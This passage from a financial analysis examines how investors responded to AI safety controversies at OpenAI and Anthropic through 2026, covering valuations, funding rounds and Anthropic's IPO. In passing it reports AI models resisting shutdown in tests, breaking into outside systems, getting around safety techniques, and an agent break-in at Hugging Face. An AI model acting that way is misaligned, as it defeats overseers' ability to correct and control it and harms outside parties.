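$730 billion / $24 billion = 30.4

In the autumn it was worth $1.25 trillion before new money, on annualised revenue of about $50 billion:

$1,250 billion / $50 billion = 25.0

The multiple was 18% lower after the break-in than before it. If it had stayed at 30.4, OpenAI would have been worth about $1.52 trillion, close to the $1.5 trillion the company thought it deserved. This method could attribute at most the difference, about $270 billion, to the break-in.

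But revenue multiples usually fall as a company grows, because investors expect each doubling of sales to be harder than the last. Between October 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI's multiple fell from about 38 to 30, or 21%. Another 21% fall would have put its valuation at about $1.2 trillion in the autumn. Investors valued the company at slightly more than that, so there is no sign of an additional discount for the break-in.

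The next table makes the same calculation for other intervals, using revenue figures that the companies announced or the press reported near each date.

| Company and interval | Controversy from the first table | Multiple before | Multiple after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to October 2024 | Safety researchers leave | 43 | 42 | −3% |
| Anthropic, March to September 2025 | Narrower security standard | 41 | 34 | −18% |
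| OpenAI, March to autumn 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | 30 | 25 | −18% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to February 2026 | None | 34 | 25 | −26% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 to March 2026 | None | 38 | 30 | −21% |

Multiples fell by an average of 13% between rounds when there was a controversy and 24% when there was none, the opposite of what would be expected if investors applied a discount for controversy. But this is poor evidence that investors rewarded it. Anthropic's revenue nearly tripled between September 2025 and February 2026, and its multiple probably fell so far because sales had exceeded even optimistic forecasts. The intervals marked "None" also had problems. In November 2025, for example, several families sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who had used ChatGPT.

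The table omits Anthropic's pause pledge because the company's revenue was changing too quickly to match with the May price. In February investors valued Anthropic at 25 times its annualised revenue of $14 billion. By early April revenue had passed $30 billion, and the May valuation of $900 billion before new money was 30 times that figure. With revenue of $36 billion, the multiple would again be 25. Revenue had grown from about $9 billion to $30 billion in just over three months, and at that pace it would have passed $36 billion about two weeks later. The multiple had therefore probably fallen somewhat between February and late May, as it had in the months before Anthropic revised the pledge.

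Investors' response to OpenAI's April 2025 framework revision is also hard to test. The company's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025. SoftBank's March 2025 investment valued OpenAI at between 26 and 47 times annualised revenue, depending on where revenue stood that month, so the multiple of 38 in the October 2025 staff share sale could be a large rise or a large fall.

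Technology companies outside these controversies also rose sharply in value. Databricks, which sells data management software, was valued at about $100 billion in late summer 2025 and $134 billion that December, and its valuation multiple rose from about 25 to 28. A rising valuation or multiple is therefore weak evidence of how investors judge a developer's safety conduct.

The autumn revenue figure is also uncertain. In late September the press reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as nearly $70 billion, based on information given to investors. On 8 October it emerged that the company had put the figure at about $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Deutscher describes the lower number as net revenue, so the two figures may count sales differently. If the $24 billion figure from March was calculated the same way as the $70 billion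 figure, the fair comparison is between those two, and the multiple fell by 41% instead of 18%.

### The round that OpenAI could not fill

Of the three developers, OpenAI has come closest to being refused by investors, during its autumn 2026 round. The table shows the round's progress alongside the safety news.

| Date in 2026 | Safety news | Funding news |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | |
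| 4 September | Reuters reports the German wiki incident | |
| 15 September | | Press reports an offer at $1.2 trillion |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | | OpenAI seeks at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion |
| 8 October | | Revenue turns out to be $20 billion lower than reported |
| 22 October | | Valuation cut to $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | | Target cut to about $20 billion |
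| 6 November | | First $11 billion arrives |
| 16 November | California sues | |
| 1 December | | Round still short of $20 billion |

The cancellation OpenAI announced on 28 September is unusual because the company was keeping a safety commitment at some disadvantage to itself. It said GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its internal safety tests. News of its $1.4 trillion valuation target came the next day. One person familiar with the talks said investors were driving the demand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). The two events were too close together for one to have caused the other, and the $1.4 trillion was a target, not an agreed price. Still, OpenAI evidently did not expect the cancellation to stop it from raising money.

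Safety had already influenced the round indirectly, through Sam Altman's decision to rule out a stock-exchange listing in 2026. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reports his explanation that OpenAI was adjusting to more capable AI and stricter safety requirements, and wanted to make decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". The private round was meant to supply the money that a listing would have raised. OpenAI had to approach a small group of investors during a market fall, partly because of a choice it attributed to safety. That could be a real cost of caution, but it resulted from a decision by OpenAI's managers rather than its investors.

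Press reports give several reasons for the poor demand, the most basic being price. Some investors objected to a price of $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI cut it by $150 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, disputes this. According to Ehsan, she said in a television interview that the $1.4 trillion figure started with a media report and never came from the company.

The revenue correction alone could explain the cut. 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026) calculated that $1.4 trillion was about 20 times the supposed revenue of $70 billion. The same multiple of the corrected $50 billion would have given a valuation of $1 trillion. The valuation fell only to $1.25 trillion, so investors accepted a higher multiple than OpenAI had apparently first proposed.

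The correction also damaged trust in the company's accounts. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors complained its finances were opaque. Their frustration is understandable. Friar said the business had grown by 70% in the third quarter, while Deutscher reports that annualised revenue rose by 77% over the whole year. If both figures measured the same thing, OpenAI grew by only about 4% in the other nine months. They probably measure different things, but investors would need the company to confirm this.

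That fits the research on listed companies, which finds that investors punish companies far more for false accounts than for harming outsiders. Other AI shares also fell on the news, as Wheatley reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026).

Investors also worried about how quickly OpenAI was spending money. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. At that rate, the $11 billion that arrived on 6 November would cover about two and a half months of losses.

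Meanwhile, American technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value on 22 October, the day OpenAI's lower price became public, according to *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026). Meta had said that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars for AI, and Nvidia's chief executive had warned of a "scarcity of capital". A week later, some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI as AI shares fell further. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 30 October the Nasdaq index was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) also links the shortfall to the sell-off and to doubts about whether AI companies can make a profit.

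OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for money and had wanted to finish its round before Anthropic's listing, because similar investors were likely to buy shares in both companies. It did not, and one investor with stakes in both called OpenAI "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's share sale.

By December OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from six people familiar with the fundraising. One adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting".

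None of the investors quoted or described in these reports named safety as a reason not to invest. The closest any report comes is Landymore's remark that fear of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the midterm elections had hurt AI shares. Voters' and politicians' concern about safety may well have contributed to that fear. But new rules would apply to every large developer, so the fear gave investors little reason to penalise OpenAI in particular.

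Investors may have had safety concerns that they did not mention. Most spoke anonymously to financial journalists, who were probably asking about price and demand. A fund that thinks an uncontrolled agent could lead to lawsuits might also say only that the valuation is too high. But the same sources were frank about embarrassing matters such as cash burn and unreliable figures, and had no obvious reason to hide safety concerns.

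Young reports that expectations for Anthropic's listing fell over the same weeks from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, a drop of 25%, while OpenAI's target fell by 11%. If investors had been punishing OpenAI for the break-in, its valuation should have fallen by more than Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, however, because both starting figures were hoped-for valuations rather than market prices, and Anthropic had a controversy of its own, having disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

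MGX and SoftBank still took part in the round, and Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz planned to. The UAE investors had an additional motive because OpenAI was negotiating for computing capacity in their country. An investor that wants a developer as a customer for its data centres has less reason to leave over a safety controversy than one that cares only about the share price.

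### Companies founded on a safety message

If investors valued safety commitments highly, they might pay extra for a company built around one. Safe Superintelligence is the most prominent such company. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and said it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September at a $5 billion valuation, and $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. It had about 20 employees and no revenue, so its revenue multiple cannot be calculated.

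Investors in Safe Superintelligence were probably paying mainly for Sutskever's record as a scientist. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, did not promise to put safety before products, yet it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, also before releasing a product. That valuation was more than twice Safe Superintelligence's in its first large round but less than half its valuation in the second. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Meta wanted the company's people and may have had little interest in its promise to delay products.

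The investors' other holdings also suggest that they may have backed Safe Superintelligence because they wanted a share of every promising laboratory, not because they preferred the safest one. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia both invested in the company in 2024 while owning shares in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz was fighting California's AI safety bill at the time.

A safety message can matter more when a company is small. Jaan Tallinn, who has long worried about AI risk, led Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another funder of AI safety work, led the next round, of $580 million. Without investors like these, Anthropic might never have grown large enough to attract later ones. But the two rounds together raised $704 million, about 1% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026, and such investors could no longer fill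 a round.

Investors in early 2026 did not pay an obvious premium for Anthropic's reputation for caution. In February, before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, investors valued it at 25 times its annualised revenue. A month later, OpenAI's investors valued that company at 30 times its annualised revenue, although Anthropic was growing faster. The two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently, so the gap could be misleading.

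Investors can also back companies that sell safety products. Goodfire sells tools for examining how AI models work internally, which developers can use to find dangerous behaviour. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investment shows that its backers expect demand for such tools, but they could expect that and still not care whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

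### How large a penalty the prices could hide

Of the three possible responses, "ignore" fits the record best, but only because no discount or reward is large enough to detect. Changes in the revenue multiple were 11 percentage points higher across the three intervals with a controversy than across the two without one. If each change has a typical error of 15%, as assumed earlier for funding rounds, the margin of error on that difference is about 27 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from an average discount of around 16% to an average reward of almost 40%.

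Investors' actions narrow the range somewhat. They oversubscribed OpenAI's August 2025 sale four months after the company loosened its framework, and they offered $1.2 trillion after the break-in without being asked. An investor who had privately cut their estimate of a developer's value by 16% could still have done both if growth had raised that estimate by more. But such a large cut would probably have shown up in the negotiations, as the $20 billion revenue correction did.

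The case that investors rewarded looser safety commitments is even weaker. They did pay more for Anthropic after it dropped its pause pledge, but its revenue had more than doubled in the meantime. If investors valued looser commitments, they should also have disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but no investor is reported to have complained about that either.

The evidence is most limited for the most important cases. Only Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed a central promise to hold back dangerous models, and its effect on investors is hard to separate from that of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which reached a crisis within days. The effect of the Hugging Face break-in on price is easier to isolate, but the break-in was an accident rather than a decision to weaken a commitment. It shows that investors tolerated a loss of control that did limited damage,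 but provides little evidence of what they would pay after one that drove away OpenAI's customers.

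## Anthropic's share sale and its first weeks of trading

When Anthropic raised money privately, it chose its investors and decided what to tell them. To sell shares to the public, it had to publish a prospectus describing anything that could seriously hurt the business, and correct any errors in it until the sale. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October 2026. Its shares have traded daily since 19 November, so outsiders can see within minutes how the price moves after news about its safety.

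### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In SpaceX's prospectus, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

In its most quoted warning, which is heavily qualified, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Other warnings were more specific. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes disclosures that Anthropic's models had tried to resist shutdown in tests, and that the most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people building chemical or biological weapons. Nolan reports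 that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have a financial interest in whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises.

Nolan lists both taking a stand on safety and nationalisation among the political risks. During Anthropic's dispute with the government over the use of its models, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

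### Why the warnings reveal little about investors' beliefs

American law gives a company strong reasons to warn about almost everything. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misleads them by leaving out an important fact. The company cannot defend itself by proving it was careful. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about optimistic forecasts when the forecasts came with specific warnings.

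Suppose Anthropic had not mentioned the risk of a catastrophic accident in its offering documents, and such an accident then halved the value of its shares. Buyers in the $93.5 billion offering could have claimed up to about $47 billion. Even if the company's lawyers had put the chance of such a claim at one in a thousand, a paragraph of warning that prevented it would have been worth up to about $47 million. The warning costs almost nothing to write, so including it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought an accident was, and even weaker evidence of what buyers thought.

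The warning wasn't new to investors either. Dario Amodei had already given an estimate of the odds, and he signed a public statement about extinction risk in 2023. The prospectus also gives no probability that an investor could use in a valuation.

Mowshowitz reports that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news from the same period that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, but some had hoped for more growth. The estimates are rough because the markets were thin, but the drop suggests that people betting on Anthropic's value paid attention to its sales.

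Companies can still be sued for wording a warning too mildly. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, which had kept describing security failures as a possibility after discovering one in its Google+ social network. Anthropic's wording became more definite as the sale approached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's paragraph about how fast its research was accelerating. In October Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

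### A safety threshold reached during the sale

The acceleration mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Under the policy, Anthropic then monitors AI development more closely, does more security research and alignment testing, and publishes risk reports.

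On 5 November the independent evaluator METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI. It also thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, just below the threshold of two, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

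In its 2 November filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic therefore told share buyers about an important safety decision in a legal document that it would not have had to publish as a private company.

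Investors had reasons to welcome the news. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Under the safety policy, reaching the threshold means greater danger, but for shareholders it is also evidence that the business plan is working. A rise in the share price after 10 November would therefore not have shown that investors were indifferent to the danger.

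Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

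### The price and who paid it

Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). It had planned a range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so the price was 6% above the top and 12% above the midpoint.

Reports of the amount raised differ because they include different shares. The figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) closing announcement, except for amounts calculated by multiplying the number of shares by the price.

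| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold by Anthropic in the initial offering | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion |
| Extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion |
| Public offering in total | 1,127,000,000 | $93.5 billion |
| Non-voting shares sold privately to seven technology companies | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion |

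The seven companies were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They provided more than a fifth of the $119.5 billion total, and most are strategic investors that sell chips or computing power to AI developers.

The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. Without the $118 billion of new money, the valuation was about $1.38 trillion, 43% more than in May and close to the $1.4 trillion implied by brokers' trades in September. The company sold every share above its planned price range despite the threshold and the coalition's statement.

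As in the private rounds, the price could still include a discount for safety, because nobody knows how much higher demand would have pushed it without the controversies.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. The gain was close to the average first-day gain for American listings since 1980, which is a little under 20%, because banks usually price new shares below what the public will pay. It therefore measures how far the banks underpriced the shares, and investors had no new safety information to explain it.

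### The rise after a training delay

On Monday 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. No particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and would try waiting 14 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

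The shares opened roughly 7% higher. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Based on the number of shares implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation, the gain added about $260 billion to the company's value.

A lower chance of ruin can hardly explain the whole rise in price. For that, investors would have had to put the chance of ruin at almost 14% before the announcement and at zero afterwards. The delay could also have helped Anthropic keep staff, protect its technology or avoid stricter regulation, but those benefits seem unlikely to be worth $260 billion when the delay was only six weeks.

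Other news may have mattered more. Over the weekend, AI insiders circulated rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors who believed the rumours might have thought more highly of its models, and Monday's opening was their first chance to trade on everything they had heard since Friday. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening, when traders had had some time to read the announcement. That later rise could reflect traders who were slower to read it, or something unrelated.

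A general rise in AI shares that day could also explain part of the gain. If AI shares had risen by 3%, and Anthropic normally moved twice as much, the abnormal return would have been about 10%.

The share price may have risen because investors were relieved that the new caution was milder than they had expected. At the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei had promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment. Anyone who feared a six-month delay would have welcomed a six-week one, even if they would have preferred none. In the same essay, Amodei also rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

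### The fall a week later

The shares kept rising that week and closed at $126 on Friday 4 December, 37% above their price a week earlier. On Monday 7 December they fell 7.4% to $116.63 during trading, according to Al Bayan's *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Amodei had said that American developers should stop only under a verifiable global agreement that included China. He doubted that China would agree and thought it more realistic to seek a worldwide slowdown, which might give safety researchers another year or two.

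These remarks contained little new, since on 30 November Amodei had made a similar case for slowing down without stopping. They could also have reassured investors, because he ruled out stopping unilaterally.

AI shares fell generally that Monday, amid worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres. Anthropic's shareholders had other reasons to sell. They had just made large gains, and about 303 million more shares, over a quarter of the number sold in the public offering, were due to become available for sale on 15 December. On the Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI had also jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors could have read that as proof of the models' power or as a reason for regulators to intervene.

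AI shares had also fallen in September, after Amodei and the heads of other AI developers urged the industry to slow down. On 14 September, Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump* (2026) reported sharp falls in Asia, and Sunil's *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (2026) linked a fall in AI stocks to Amodei's call. Companies that supply every developer would lose sales in an industry-wide slowdown, but a six-week delay at one developer would hardly affect them. This could explain why Anthropic's shares rose in November although AI shares had fallen in September. However, the November essay also called for limits on the whole industry, so the two cases do not fully separate how investors respond to one company's caution from how they respond to an industry-wide slowdown.

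### Too few days to tell

Anthropic's share price often changed sharply in this period. On its second day of trading, it fell by as much as 12% to $85.12 during a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026). It fell sharply again on 24 November as technology shares resumed their decline, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). On 3 December it rose 8.3%.

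If the standard deviation of Anthropic's daily abnormal return is 6%, only a move of about 12% or more is statistically significant. The rise of 15.9% on 30 November would pass this test and the fall on 7 December would not. But an estimate of 6% from only ten other days of trading is very uncertain. The true standard deviation could be from about 4% to 11%, which puts the threshold for significance between 8% and 21%, so the rise may not be significant.

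Ten days are also too few to establish how much Anthropic's share price usually moves with the market. If the Nasdaq typically moved 1.5% a day, an estimated β of 2, meaning the shares move 2% for each 1% move in the index, would have a margin of error of about ±2.5. On a day when the index fell 2%, the expected change in Anthropic's share price could be anywhere from a 9% fall to a 1% rise.

More data would help with both problems, but it would have to come from many announcements, because another day of trading cannot separate the effect of the training delay from that of the encryption rumours. With the same 6% standard deviation, researchers would need about 35 independent announcements for a 50% chance of detecting an average response of 2%.

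Even a clear investor response to the delay would be only indirect evidence of how investors react to safety backsliding, because Anthropic was adding a precaution. Investors who reward a short delay might not punish a company for dropping a promise. For example, they could value the delay because it protects the model from theft, but welcome the end of an expensive test for biological-weapons risks. Anthropic did not break a commitment by reaching the research threshold either.

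A more direct test could come in January. Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it instead started training without meeting its own standard, a listed developer would have publicly broken its word on a known date. Even then, the shares would probably have to move by more than 10% before anyone could be confident that investors had reacted.
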